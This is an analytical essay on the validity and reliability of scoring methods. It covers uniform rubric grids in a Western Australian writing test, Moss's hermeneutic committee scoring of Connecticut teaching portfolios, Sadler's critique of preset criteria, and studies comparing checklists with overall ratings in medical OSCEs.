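*Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) provides evidence from an annual writing test in Western Australia, for which all pupils in certain grades wrote a story. About 200 trained human graders scored some 87,000 stories a year on nine criteria, including spelling, vocabulary, subject matter, text organisation and an overall "on-balance" judgment. Seven of the nine criteria had the same scale, from 0 to 7.

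Most rubrics are grids with the same number of levels for each criterion. Humphry and Heldsinger argue that designers choose this layout for convenience, since no theory of learning implies that spelling and organisation develop through the same number of distinguishable stages. Graders have to invent distinctions or rely on a general judgment when a criterion has more levels than they can tell apart, and they can't record differences they see when it has too few.

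In Western Australia, total scores bunched around 9, 18 and 27, the totals a pupil gets from nine 1s, nine 2s or nine 3s. About 55% of pupils got the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. The pattern appeared five years in a row, but not in the same pupils' reading and mathematics scores. In effect, the writing test sorted the whole population into three groups. At one large high school, about 40% of pupils had totals between 25 and 29 out of 60.

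The halo effect was the obvious explanation. To test it, Humphry and Heldsinger had 27 graders score 632 stories, with each grader scoring only one criterion. Nine people therefore scored each story, without seeing one another's scores. The repeated scores persisted, so one grader's impression carrying over from criterion to criterion could not be the main cause. However, the experiment can't rule out that the nine graders formed similar impressions of the same story.

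The rubric's wording was part of the problem. A pupil who wrote "a beginning and a complication" met the second level for form. That pupil had also, almost by definition, connected two ideas, which met the second level for text organisation. The researchers rewrote the descriptions to remove such overlaps and had 20 graders try them on 300 stories, but this reduced the repetition only modestly.

Next, the state's assessment team built a new rubric from about 100 sample stories, with as many levels for each criterion as they could distinguish. They found seven levels of vocabulary but only three of paragraphing.

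| | Original rubric | Redesigned rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criteria | 9 | 10 |
| Levels per criterion | 6 to 8 | 3 to 7 |
| Maximum total | 60 | 42 |
| Distribution of totals | Peaks near 9, 18 and 27 | One smooth peak |
| Internal consistency | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The distribution stayed smooth for the three years of testing that the study covers after the change. The programme still marked about 72,000 stories a year, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Humphry and Heldsinger conclude that the original grid had forced scores on different criteria to be alike, which kept graders from recording real differences between pupils.

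The smooth curve does not prove that graders had begun to judge each criterion independently, because when the scales have different lengths, even a grader who scores everything from one general impression will stop producing totals that cluster at multiples of nine. Humphry and Heldsinger also draw on graders' comments and detailed score patterns, and they describe the shape of the distribution as only a symptom. The team had also changed some of the criteria, for example by splitting punctuation in two and adding paragraphing, so the number of levels may not explain the whole improvement.

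In a separate check on the new rubric, twenty judges compared pairs of stories and chose the better one in each pair. The researchers calculated a scale from these choices, and it correlated 0.921 with the rubric scores. This is strong evidence that the new rubric tracked what judges regarded as good writing, but without the same correlation for the old rubric, we can't tell how much validity improved.

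The study supports only part of the critics' argument. The reliability figures in the table measure how closely pupils' scores on different criteria are related, and repeated scores inflate them. They do not measure agreement between graders, which the study does not report for either rubric. The study therefore shows that a rubric with nine criteria can have an excellent reliability coefficient while capturing much less information than nine distinct criteria would, but not that a drive for agreement caused the loss. Humphry and Heldsinger had seen similar runs of repeated scores in other Australian programmes but did not try to establish how widespread the problem is.

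### What a better rubric can do

Western Australia's remedy was another rubric, and Australia's national tests later adopted a version of it. This fits the main reply to the critics, that they have described bad rubrics. Wiggins himself defends good ones. In his dialogue he compares complex work to a meal, which can taste excellent and look terrible. A grader who has to score taste and appearance separately can't let one hide the other. Similarly, a grader whose rubric lists originality can notice it when she would otherwise have noticed only the organisation.

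Wiggins recommends giving priority to whether the work achieved its purpose, such as whether a history paper's argument was convincing. To test a draft rubric, he asks whether somebody could meet every criterion and still perform the task badly, in which case the criteria are wrong. He denies that judging a work's effect is too subjective, and thinks "organization" is vaguer. He may be right, but he gives no figures for how well graders agree about either. His favourite example is a teacher in Maine who gave oral presentations one of two grades, depending on whether they had kept the class on the edge of their seats. The same presentation might have received a lower grade with a different audience.

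Rubrics can also improve scores by leaving things out. Graders should ignore legibility, for example, if the score is supposed to represent writing ability, though Broad includes it in his complaint that rubrics omit criteria readers really use. Suppose a rubric persuaded the panel from the first section that favored long essays to disregard length, and nothing else changed. Reliability would fall from 0.80 to 0.67, because the graders would no longer share a bias, but the correlation with quality would rise from 0.63 to 0.82. If some graders preferred long essays and others short ones, the same instruction would raise both agreement and validity.

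Graders do not always follow such instructions. Humphry and Heldsinger describe an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) in which participants graded a piece of writing once with a rubric and once without. The writing's mechanical features influenced them more than its content, even when they had the rubric.

The critics also disagree about how far they can set agreement aside. Huot argues that when teachers who know a course and its students make the decisions, agreement between independent graders becomes largely irrelevant. *Theory Under Construction*, a chapter of the book *Coming to Terms*, shares many of his criticisms but replies that educational measurement still treats reliability as a condition of validity. Writing teachers who borrow that field's theory of validity can't simply discard the condition.

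Whether rubrics have narrowed writing assessment also depends on what would have been used instead. *(Re)Articulating Writing Assessment*, the book that contains Huot's chapter, recounts that researchers were calling essay tests unreliable as early as 1912 and that the College Board dropped them in 1941 under wartime pressure to test and admit students. Broad objects to rubrics but credits them with making it acceptable and affordable to assess students' own writing again, when schools were under constant pressure to use multiple-choice grammar tests. Those tests covered less of writing than even a five-part rubric does.

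## The hermeneutic alternative to independent scoring

In a 1994 article called "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?", the educational measurement theorist Pamela Moss questioned the practice of having each grader work alone. She proposed that, for some assessments, a group of well-informed readers should interpret the work together and argue about it until they reach a decision.

Moss started from a problem Vermont had encountered. Graders of varied portfolios may agree too little for their scores to support important decisions about individuals. More standardized tasks would raise agreement, but Moss thought they could not document certain intellectual activities at all.

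### Moving between the part and the whole

Scholars first developed hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, for reading scripture, law and classical texts. *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment* (O'Neill, 2011) quotes Moss's definition of a hermeneutic assessment, in which readers interpret a candidate's collected work as a whole, in light of its parts. Those who know most about the context have the most say. Readers base their interpretation on evidence from the work and its setting, and on "a rational debate among the community of interpreters".

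Philosophers call the movement between part and whole the hermeneutic circle. Schutz and Moss (2004), in *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio Assessment*, take the idea from Hans-Georg Gadamer and compare it to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. A small notch in the outline hardly matters if it is a dent in the duck's head, but it matters a great deal if it is the rabbit's mouth. Viewers use the notch to decide which animal they are seeing, but they also need an animal in mind to interpret the notch.

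Similarly, suppose a student submits a portfolio of four tidy essays and one rambling story. Read alone, the story is poor work. A reader who has finished the essays may see it as a first attempt at something harder, then return to the essays and notice how few risks the student took in them. Another reader may conclude that the student can write only by following a formula. Both can look for more evidence, such as an early draft that might show whether the student changed the story deliberately. Gadamer also described a circle between the text and the reader's preconceptions, which she may have to revise as she reads.

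Moss wanted readers to use background knowledge, which independent scoring usually keeps from graders so that it can't sway them. *Theory Under Construction* reports that she returned to this idea in 1996 with the example of teaching portfolios, which graders often score one entry at a time, without seeing the other entries or knowing anything about the teacher. She asked whether expert readers who knew the candidate's work across several performances might reach a fairer and more valid decision.

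Moss favored debate because people who score alone never have to defend their interpretations. If one reader gives a portfolio a 2 and another gives it a 6, the average is a 4, which neither reader thinks is right. In a discussion, one may point out evidence the other missed, and either may change her mind. Moss expected the final decision to come from consensus or compromise. She complained that the usual procedures for securing agreement excluded readers' values and their knowledge of the context, and so cut short any discussion of the particular performance.

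Moss's own examples are hiring and tenure, which academics already decide in roughly this way. The members of a committee normally read a candidate's whole file and argue about it, instead of sending her publications to one anonymous scorer and her teaching record to another and adding up the points. The examples show that educators trust the method with important decisions, including those about their own careers, but not that the decisions are good. People complain about favouritism in hiring too.

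### What Moss denies

Moss thinks some assessments can be valid without reliability, by which she means the measured consistency of independent observations, such as different readers' scores. From a hermeneutic perspective, she writes, insisting on reliability "can be criticized as arbitrarily authoritarian and counterproductive".

Moss does not deny that reliability matters. She accepts that psychometricians care about it because they want to be fair to the people affected, and that careful training can bring readers to acceptable levels of agreement. She wanted to add an option for cases where agreement is difficult or impossible. O'Neill thinks that many writing scholars missed this and answered yes too enthusiastically to the question in Moss's title.

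Moss and Schutz explicitly reject the view that every interpretation is as good as any other, arguing that people usually understand each other well enough to get by. They call a judgment "reasonable" when people who share the relevant values and methods would recognise it as such. In their view, some bodies of evidence support more than one reasonable judgment, and they looked for examples in teacher licensing.

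### Three pairs of readers in Connecticut

Connecticut was field-testing a portfolio assessment that a consortium of states had developed for new teachers of English. Each candidate documented one or two units of teaching, about eight to ten hours of lessons, with plans, videotapes, marked student work and written reflections. The readers were experienced teachers who trained on benchmark portfolios and had to pass a test on two more before they could score.

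Readers worked in pairs. Each reader first noted evidence under a set of guiding questions and summarised the patterns she saw. The partners then resolved their differences and agreed on a score. The possible scores were 1 ("conditional"), 2 ("basic", which counted as a pass), 3 ("proficient") and 4 ("advanced"). Once the system was fully running, a teacher who failed in both the second and third years would have to complete more coursework or a field placement and reapply for the initial licence.

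Schutz and Moss had three pairs of readers evaluate the same portfolio, with no contact between the pairs. The portfolio came from a man who taught reading to 18 seventh-grade students in an urban school and covered a unit on the civil rights movement. One pair gave it a 1, another a 3 and the third a 4, although the readers had noticed many of the same things, as the table shows.

| Evidence | Charlene and Iris (1) | Robert and Sandra (3) | Burt and Dani (4) |
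|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's goals | "Lofty", and mostly not met | Beyond basic but realistic, and largely met | Clear, and met |
| Video of a class discussion | Question and answer, with many missed chances for interpretation | Mostly question and answer, but a few questions put students in Eisenhower's shoes | Question and answer, which annoyed Dani, but not all of it literal |
| Video of students criticising each other's drafts | Impressive students, but a teacher who could not let go | Skilful prompting, but a mixed message about control | A teacher who trusted his students and kept out of their way |
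| His remarks about slower readers | Low expectations | Attention to different ways of learning | Determination that nobody should slip through the cracks |

Schutz and Moss call each pair's overall picture a "story". Once a pair began to form a story, it influenced how they interpreted later evidence. Charlene said that after watching the video, she began to doubt every entry in the teacher's daily log that mentioned a "discussion". Iris wondered whether he could have fitted so much into 45-minute lessons. Dani saw the same shortage of personal responses from students and described it in more detail than anyone else. But she presumed that the teacher would do more with personal responses later, because he had shown that he knew they were needed.

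The readers also had to guess at the teacher's motives. Robert could not tell why he had left some papers ungraded and called it "either gutsy or stupid". Sandra suggested that the class had worn him out. They eventually decided that he had done it deliberately, for pedagogical reasons, and gave him credit for that, though they disagreed with the choice.

None of the pairs appears to have rushed to judgment. Charlene and Iris acknowledged the teacher's strengths, and Burt and Dani acknowledged that he was controlling. In separate interviews, four of the six readers said that the portfolio might deserve a different score from the one they had given it.

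Schutz and Moss conclude that most of the differences came from the stories and not from what the readers saw or valued. The part about values is harder to accept, because the readers seem to have applied different standards. Robert and Sandra thought the students had reached a "critical" understanding because they had learned to see what it was like to be Black in America at the time, whereas Charlene and Iris did not think the teacher had got his students beyond the literal meaning of the material. Dani made allowances for the students' age and gave the teacher credit for teaching history instead of literature. The readers may, however, have arrived at these standards while trying to make sense of this portfolio. Schutz and Moss do not claim to have found what caused the gap in scores, and they present fewer than half of the issues from their analysis.

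The second portfolio covered a unit on a young adult novel, including a mock trial of one of the characters. All three pairs gave it a 1 and described a teacher who controlled everything, had no clear purpose for his activities and expected little of his students. They disagreed on details. One pair saw strengths in his classroom management, while the other two thought he couldn't control the class.

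Sandra first attributed the grammatical mistakes in this teacher's writing to poor editing. Then she saw him make similar mistakes while working with students in the videos, and came to agree with the others that he lacked some basic knowledge of English. This is how the hermeneutic circle should work, with later evidence correcting an earlier interpretation. The civil rights portfolio contained no similar evidence to rule out two of the three stories.

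We can't judge from these two portfolios how common such ambiguity is, because trainers had identified the first as hard to score before anyone in the study read it and had chosen the second as a clear example of its score level. Most portfolios presumably fall between the two.

### How separate scoring can hide an ambiguity

Testing experts often advise programmes with low agreement to split portfolios into parts, give the parts to different graders and specify in advance how to combine the scores. Schutz and Moss accept that this improves agreement but object that it also removes the occasions on which a grader would notice conflicting evidence.

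A grader who scored only the civil rights teacher's daily logs would have had no reason to doubt that "discussion" meant discussion, and might have given the logs a 4. Another who scored only the video of his class discussion might have given it a 2. Other graders would probably have agreed with each of them, and the teacher would have received a reliable average of 3. Nobody would have had to decide whether the video undermined the logs, though that question was one of the main things that separated Charlene and Iris from the other pairs. Whoever wrote the formula for combining the scores would have decided how much each one counted without seeing the portfolio.

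Agreement between readers of the whole portfolio can also conceal the problem. If only two of the three pairs had read it, the chance that they were the pairs who gave it a 3 and a 4 would have been one in three. Many programmes would count those scores as agreement, and the teacher would have passed without anyone learning that trained readers could also fail him.

Training may have a similar effect. The National Board for Professional Teaching Standards, which certifies experienced teachers, included difficult portfolios in its training but assigned each a predetermined score. It gave trainers a script with instructions to announce the "true score" and not to let assessors dominate the discussion with arguments against it. Schutz and Moss admit that their selection of phrases is lopsided, and call the Board's practices the most thoughtful they have seen in a conventional programme. But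 if a portfolio has no single reasonable score, this training teaches assessors to agree on one.

Few researchers compare scoring methods by anything except consistency and efficiency, so it is hard to say how much the choice of method affects validity. Schutz and Moss cite one exception, a 1995 article by Swanson, Norman and Linn on assessment in the health professions, which reported a case where the more reliable scoring method correlated less well with the outcome of interest. Critics of narrow rubrics predict this pattern, but one case can't establish that it is typical.

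### Mislevy's reply

In *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, the psychometrician Robert Mislevy (1994) answered Moss by distinguishing two senses of reliability. He argued that validity is possible without particular reliability statistics, such as correlations between raters or KR-20, which measures how consistently people perform across test items scored right or wrong. Each statistic suits some problems and not others. But validity does require reliability in the sense of evidence credible enough to support the intended conclusion. For example, a licensing board that approved a good teacher on the basis of forged lesson plans would have made the right decision only by luck.

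Mislevy, Wilson and colleagues develop this broader sense in *Psychometric Principles in Student Assessment* (2002). They treat an assessment as an argument, using terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Data support a claim through a warrant, a generalization that justifies inferring the claim from the data. The argument is weaker if the data have good alternative explanations. Reliability then concerns how much we learn about a person from the performances we observe.

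This framework helps with the Connecticut dispute, for example with the claim that the civil rights teacher could not lead a discussion. The data for this claim are a video in which he mostly asked questions and took answers. The warrant is that teachers who can lead a discussion will usually do so when they film one for their licence. Burt and Dani's alternative explanation was that non-fiction required more control, and that he would use less when teaching a novel. A video of him teaching a novel would help to decide between these explanations, but having more graders score the existing video would not, however closely they agreed.

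Moss and Mislevy therefore disagree less than it first appears, since she objects only to requiring the narrower kind of reliability in every case. In a 2004 version of his reply, which O'Neill quotes, Mislevy says that hermeneutics offers insights into drawing conclusions from large and varied bodies of evidence. But he wants people to understand the principles behind psychometric methods first, and his reply still requires hermeneutic readers to show that their conclusions are credible in some other way if they don't use agreement between independent graders.

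A coherent story is not enough to show that the readers' interpretation is right. Schutz and Moss describe an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students discussed a personal problem with a counsellor, then asked a series of yes-or-no questions over an intercom. The answers came in a random order. Nearly all the students made sense of them anyway, often by reinterpreting earlier answers or even their own questions, and said they could see what the counsellor had in mind. Schutz and Moss use the experiment to argue that readers cannot help constructing stories. It also raises a serious concern about their method, because it shows that people can move diligently between part and whole and still reach a convincing interpretation of random answers.

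A stronger check would be to give the same work to a second committee that knows nothing of the first. Schutz and Moss in effect did this, since each of their pairs acted as a small committee, discussing the evidence and reaching a consensus. The three consensus scores covered almost the whole scale. Moss could fairly reply that these readers were short of time and under pressure to find a "correct" score, so they didn't have the open debate she had in mind. Even so, the result shows that consensus within one group is weak evidence that another group would agree. Independent judgments therefore still need to be compared, but between committees instead of individual graders.

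### Dominance and conformity

Members of a committee may agree because one of them is senior, stubborn or quick to speak. The Connecticut study contains signs of this. Charlene had taught for much less time than Iris, and Schutz and Moss think she might have given a score above 1 with a more equal partner. Dani had argued about whether the portfolio deserved a 3 or a 4 before Burt convinced her it was a 4. Trainers had told readers to honour their disagreements, but across several such projects the researchers found that partners very quickly adopted each other's way of seeing, partly because they had little time.

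Conformity reduces the benefit of having several graders. If $k$ graders each have an error variance of $V$, and the errors of any two of them correlate at $r$, the error variance of their average is

$$\frac{V\,[1 + (k-1)r]}{k}$$

In the examination from the section on agreement, true scores and a single grader's errors each had a variance of 50, so one grader's reliability was 0.50 and four independent graders reached 0.80. If discussion leads the four to share errors, so that $r$ is 0.5, reliability falls to 0.62, lower than for two independent graders. If all four adopt one member's view, reliability falls to 0.50, although the committee appears unanimous.

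The calculation leaves out one benefit of deliberation because it assumes that members pass on their errors without correcting any. A reader who notices something important on a video can correct everyone else's mistake, which can't happen when independent scores are simply averaged. Schutz and Moss did not measure whether this correction outweighed the spread of errors.

Moss answers this objection by saying that the debate should be rational, with people giving way to evidence and not to rank. This reply is weak because it doesn't explain how to achieve that. A more practical safeguard is for members to write down their scores and reasons before they talk, and for the committee to keep those records. Connecticut's readers did evaluate portfolios individually first, but they sat in the same room, watched the videotape together and sometimes commented to each other as they worked. Properly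 separating readers at this stage would make it possible to see who changed their mind and why. It would also make independent scoring the first step of the hermeneutic method.

### Shared prejudice

Discussion is least likely to correct a mistake that everyone makes. If everyone on a committee believes that good teachers speak in a certain way, nobody will challenge the belief, and a candidate from outside the group who speaks differently may fail. Moss's preference for readers who know the context could make this worse. People who know a school or profession well have often absorbed its assumptions, and they may also know the candidate.

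Defenders of the hermeneutic approach can answer that readers who must give reasons expose their assumptions to challenge. This is a stronger defense than saying that independent graders share prejudices too, like the panel in the first section whose members all rewarded length, because that shows only that both methods have the problem. Charlene said that the teacher underestimated his slower students and cited the way he paired them with others, while Sandra admired the same pairings. On one committee, each would have had to explain what the pairings proved, whereas two separate scores would not have shown that they interpreted the pairings differently.

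This works only if at least one committee member sees things differently and feels able to say so. It therefore depends on who appoints the members, and a programme that chooses them only for their familiarity with the context lacks this protection. Fears about personal favouritism may be easier to answer. In Vermont, teachers scored their own students' writing hardly any higher than other graders did, although a teacher has less reason to show favouritism when scoring a portfolio of classwork than when judging a colleague's licence.

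### Cost

Schutz and Moss suggest that readers look deliberately for conflicting evidence and alternative stories, and flag the portfolios in which they find them. They do not recommend debating every portfolio, which would be very expensive. A programme could give the flagged portfolios a longer reading, ask the candidate for an interview or more documents, or refer the case to a larger committee. It could also leave the scores alone and use the flags for research. Schutz and Moss warn that more evidence sometimes makes a case harder to decide, and that flags would identify more problem cases than discrepant scores do now, perhaps more than a programme has the resources to resolve.

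This is the best of the hermeneutic answers because a programme can accept the point about cost and still keep most of the benefit. It depends on readers recognising ambiguity. The trainers recognised it in the civil rights portfolio, and most of the readers had doubts about their scores, but Burt said he felt "very" confident in his 4 and Robert seemed settled on a 3. A programme would probably have to let any one reader flag a portfolio, even if her partner saw no difficulty. It is unknown whether readers can also sort the less extreme cases.

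### What a failed candidate can appeal to

Under independent scoring, a candidate who fails can ask for another grader, and the programme can tell her how often a second grader would have reached a different result. A committee that reaches consensus through discussion can't easily offer either, but it can give reasons for its decision. *Theory Under Construction* describes how Delandshere and Petrosky, who developed a certification procedure for the National Board, had judges write interpretive summaries of each teacher's work. The Board also needed scores, and Delandshere and Petrosky found converting the summaries into scores contrived and somewhat arbitrary. They thought a score was enough for a certification decision but gave little useful information about the teaching.

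A candidate who is given reasons for a score has something specific to dispute. Charlene discounted the help the civil rights teacher had given a student who was learning English, because she thought the student had come to him after school without an invitation. If that was wrong, he could have said so and perhaps proved it, which he couldn't have done if he had been given only a score of 1.

But everyone involved in his appeal might then accept the facts and still tell different stories about them. Schutz and Moss found each pair's case convincing, so a teacher who failed could say, correctly, that equally qualified readers with equally good reasons would have called him advanced. More explanation from Charlene and Iris would not answer him. Schutz and Moss would send such a case to a committee that acts for the profession and weighs the consequences of passing or failing the candidate.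 When they tried such open discussions on three portfolios, the readers began to consider the needs of the wider system as well as the candidate's.

That would be defensible, but the committee would then be deciding whether he or his future students should bear the risk of a mistake, rather than reporting how well he teaches, and it can't settle that question from the portfolio. A licensing body could at least publish a rule in advance, for example that a candidate passes unless the readers can rule out every reasonable interpretation on which he is competent. Without a rule, two candidates with equally ambiguous portfolios could get different results because their committees had different attitudes to risk, and neither would have clear grounds for an appeal.

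## Overall expert judgment in place of detailed criteria

Members of a hermeneutic committee have to explain their interpretations to one another, but many examiners doubt that explanations can capture everything that matters. An experienced teacher often sees that one essay is better than another before she can say why, and a list of criteria written beforehand may cover only part of what she noticed. These examiners would let experts give each piece of work one overall grade and add their reasons afterwards, if at all.

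### Sadler's case against preset criteria

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) develops this view for university work that has no single right answer, such as essays, designs and client interviews. Universities commonly give students a list of criteria along with the task, and the teacher scores each criterion and adds up the scores. Sadler argues that this method can produce the wrong grade even if the teacher makes no mistakes. He calls the flaw "indeterminacy" and distinguishes it from vagueness, which a clearer rubric could fix.

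One source of the flaw is that lists leave out criteria. Published lists for written work usually contain 6 to 12, but Sadler had once collected more than 50 from such lists and could have found others. A teacher may therefore find that an essay's main strength isn't on her list. Since the list is in effect a promise to students about how she will grade them, she can't openly give credit for that strength. She has to ignore it or quietly raise the scores for other criteria. Some qualities might never appear on any list, because people learn to recognise them through experience and cannot put them into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this "tacit knowledge".

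Criteria also overlap, even when they look distinct on paper. After scoring the first few, a teacher often finds that she has already covered everything she wanted to say under the later ones. Words such as "coherence" mean different things to different teachers, and even to one teacher in different assignments, so graders must interpret the criteria as well as the work.

The last problem is that rubrics add up the scores for separate criteria. If a rubric has six criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, there are 1,751 ways to get a total of 18. An essay with a brilliant argument and terrible organisation can get the same total as one that is mediocre throughout. Sadler thinks that experts often use other rules without realising it. They may require a minimum standard on every criterion, or let one outstanding quality outweigh several faults. They also respond to combinations, for example by valuing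 an ambitious argument more when the evidence for it is sound. An ordinary rubric with six criteria takes no account of how any of the 15 possible pairs interact.

According to Sadler, many teachers first decide what grade the work deserves, then adjust the scores for the criteria until the total matches. This may produce the right grade, but it makes the separate scores misleading as feedback. Sadler drew these observations from conversations with academics in many fields, and he does not estimate how often each problem occurs.

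Under Sadler's strict test, a list of criteria is adequate only if nobody can find outstanding work that falls short on one of the criteria, or work that is strong on all of them but not good. Wiggins's test for a draft rubric covers only the second possibility. Few lists of essay criteria would pass both parts of Sadler's test. Sadler excludes some technical tasks from his argument because their criteria may fully define quality, as when a solution only has to be correct, efficient and robust.

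The argument is weakest when the overall grade and the total disagree. Sadler assumes that the work has a "true" grade, which both methods try to approximate, and he expects overall judgment to come closer. But he admits that only further human judgments could confirm this. He also acknowledges research in which simple formulas predicted outcomes at least as well as experts did, and in which equal or even random weights worked almost as well as carefully calculated ones. He replies that those researchers could check predictions against something independent, such as a later medical test, while essay graders cannot. That is a fair reason not to assume that formulas would grade essays well, but it applies equally to experts.

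Overall grading has well-documented faults of its own. A middling essay gets a lower grade if the grader has just read several excellent ones, and graders may favour students they like or become stricter as they tire. Sadler lists these faults himself and concludes that traditional overall grading is not good enough either. He suspects that scoring by criteria has many of the same faults, since each score is still somebody's judgment.

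### Checklists and overall ratings in clinical examinations

In medicine, candidates' level of training can partly make up for the lack of an independent check. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move through timed stations, each with a task such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. Examiners can tick off actions on a checklist, rate the performance as a whole, or do both. Researchers can then see which scores rise with training. Training is only a rough guide to skill, but it doesn't come from the examiners' forms.

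The best-known result favours overall ratings. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared medical students, trainee family doctors and experienced family physicians. The experienced physicians received significantly higher overall ratings than the other two groups but significantly lower checklist scores, according to *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023). The usual explanation is that novices ask every question they can think of, while experts reach the diagnosis with a few and lose a mark for each checklist question they skip.

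If so, a better checklist might give credit for the way experts conduct an interview. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) looked for suitable items by videotaping 14 people at each of the three levels in two 15-minute interviews and classifying everything they said. Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the experts'. Only the use of summary statements differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers concluded that the patterns were "subtle and not amenable to counting and classification". We would expect this from Sadler's claim about tacit criteria. But with 14 people in each group, the study could also have missed real differences that a checklist could include.

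Wood and Pugh object that a "doctrine" about checklists has grown out of Hodges's first study, which used only two psychiatry stations. They examined 27 stations from three sittings of an examination for internal medicine residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training. Only one station showed overall ratings rising with training while checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, the two rose equally. This evidence is much broader than Hodges's, but the residents were all in their first four years, and the penalty for skipping steps may appear only among more experienced doctors.

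Overall ratings have stronger support in surgery. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgery residents, with one to six years of training, on eight simulated operations. Two surgeons watched each operation. One completed a checklist and then an overall rating scale, and the other used only the rating scale. The checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variance in the residents' level of training, and adding the first surgeon's overall ratings raised this to 71%. Completing the checklist first did not make those ratings any more reliable or valid. Surgeons who knew that a resident was senior might have rated that resident generously, but the results were very similar when the researchers used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations. This comparison is closer to the check that Sadler found missing for essays.

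Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013), in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, found that an overall rating and a checklist reflected experience about equally well. They had 15 interns, 15 residents and 15 consultants make ultrasound recordings of the same healthy man's heart. An expert scored all the recordings without knowing who had made them. Level of expertise correlated 0.76 with the overall rating and 0.74 with the checklist total, and both scores separated all three groups. When a second expert scored ten of the recordings, the two experts agreed much better on the checklist total (0.95) than on the overall rating (0.61).

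Much of that advantage probably arose because the checklist gave zero for any missing image, and two experts will rarely disagree about whether an image exists. When Nielsen and colleagues used average item scores instead of totals, agreement fell to 0.66. The score ranges also suggest that one consultant had the problem Hodges described. The lowest checklist total among the consultants was 109, about the same as the typical intern's, yet no consultant received an overall rating below "adequate".

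This checklist itself required expert judgment, because the rater graded each feature of an image from 1 to 5. A checklist of yes-or-no items did much worse in Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues' *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (2014). In the study, 144 Dutch residents each treated one simulated emergency patient. Examiners recorded on a checklist whether each critical action was correct and timely, scored clinical skill and communication on a nine-item competency scale, and gave an overall mark out of ten. Eight examiners then rescored videos of 22 residents. Agreement was only 0.30 for correctness and 0.39 for timeliness, compared with 0.49 for the clinical items and 0.50 for the overall mark. The checklist was the least reliable of the three formats, although the competency scale's communication items had even lower agreement, at 0.27.

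The examiners came from different medical specialties, and interviews revealed that they disagreed about which checklist items were relevant. Sadler's point about interpretation applies here even to yes-or-no items, which one might have expected to need none.

Checklist scores also correlated only 0.13 with the competency scale and 0.19 with the overall mark, while those two correlated 0.85 with each other. The low correlations exaggerate the disagreement because residents saw different cases. The average checklist score was 40% on one case but above 90% on the other three, while overall marks hardly differed between cases, so much of the variation in checklist scores reflected the case and not the resident. A rough calculation from each case's averages and spreads suggests correlations of about 0.3 and 0.4 among residents who saw the same patient. These are still low, particularly as the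 same examiner completed all the forms.

In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, Read, Bell and colleagues (2015) asked six raters with experience of OSCEs and six without to score videos of 12 veterinary students at four stations. Both groups scored more reliably with broad rating scales than with checklists. The inexperienced raters gained more, even though detailed criteria might be expected to help them most. But they always completed the checklist first, so it may have taught them what to look for.

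Schneider, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Abdominal ultrasound performance assessment*, avoided that problem by giving the two forms to different assessors, who watched the same 80 students at the same time. Both forms covered the same five areas, but one had detailed instructions for each task and the other had only brief, general prompts. The general form was somewhat more reliable, even though nearly all the assessors were tutors close to the students' level. The researchers projected that an examination would need ten stations with the general form, and 13 with the detailed one, to reach their usual standard of reliability.

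When the same examiner completes both a checklist and a global rating, the scores tend to be close, but not always. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, compared the two for 93 medical students at 20 stations in Saudi Arabia. The scores shared between 35% and 87% of their variance, depending on the station. The lowest figure came from a physical examination station where the average mark was 98%, which left little variation to compare. Shared variance ranged from 40% to 85% among history-taking stations alone, so the type of task does not predict it well. Mahmoud, also using one examiner for both forms, found a correlation of 0.86 across 71 students.

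The table compares the main reliability results with figures pooled from a larger set of 45 studies, all of which used both formats in simulations for health professionals.

| Comparison | What the figure measures | Checklist or detailed scale | Overall or broad scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regehr and colleagues | Consistency across stations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Agreement between two raters | 0.95 | 0.61 |
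| Dankbaar and colleagues | Agreement between raters | 0.30 and 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Read and colleagues, experienced raters | Reliability across raters and stations | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Read and colleagues, inexperienced raters | Reliability across raters and stations | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Schneider and colleagues | Reliability across stations | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Pooled studies | Agreement between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
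| Pooled studies | Consistency across stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

In the pooled studies, overall ratings and checklist scores correlated 0.76 with each other and usually related about equally well to other measures, such as level of training. The clearest difference is that a candidate's overall ratings vary less from station to station than her checklist scores do. This could mean that overall ratings reflect a general competence that checklists miss, or that examiners reward a confident manner, which a candidate shows at every station.

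In the two-trait example from the earlier section, a narrower rubric at least improved agreement. Clinical checklists often don't, so an examining body that breaks a performance into small items may lose coverage without improving agreement. But small items don't always cause this loss. A yes-or-no item records only whether something happened, so it is a poor measure of people skilled enough to leave steps out. The echocardiography items recorded how well people did each thing, and consultants scored highest on them.

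Smee (2007) warns in *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies* that generic scales for overall ratings may also represent clinical expertise too narrowly. An examiner who uses the same scale for every patient might give a high rating to a doctor who was courteous and well organised but didn't ask the most important question.

The scoring form also affects what candidates do. Mahmoud describes a study by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions to gather facts, while those who expected broader ratings asked more open questions and paid more attention to their relationship with the patient. Each group did better on the form it had expected. The results of comparing the two forms therefore depend partly on which form the candidates expected.

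### Smith's expert readers at Pittsburgh

The University of Pittsburgh built a system based on overall judgment to place new students in writing courses. William L. Smith studied eight years of these placements and published his results in 1993. *Wrestling with Positivism*, another chapter of *Coming to Terms*, describes how he compared two groups of readers. One had trained in the usual way on sample essays. The other had recently taught the courses they were placing students in. Training produced acceptable agreement among readers, but recent teaching experience produced more.

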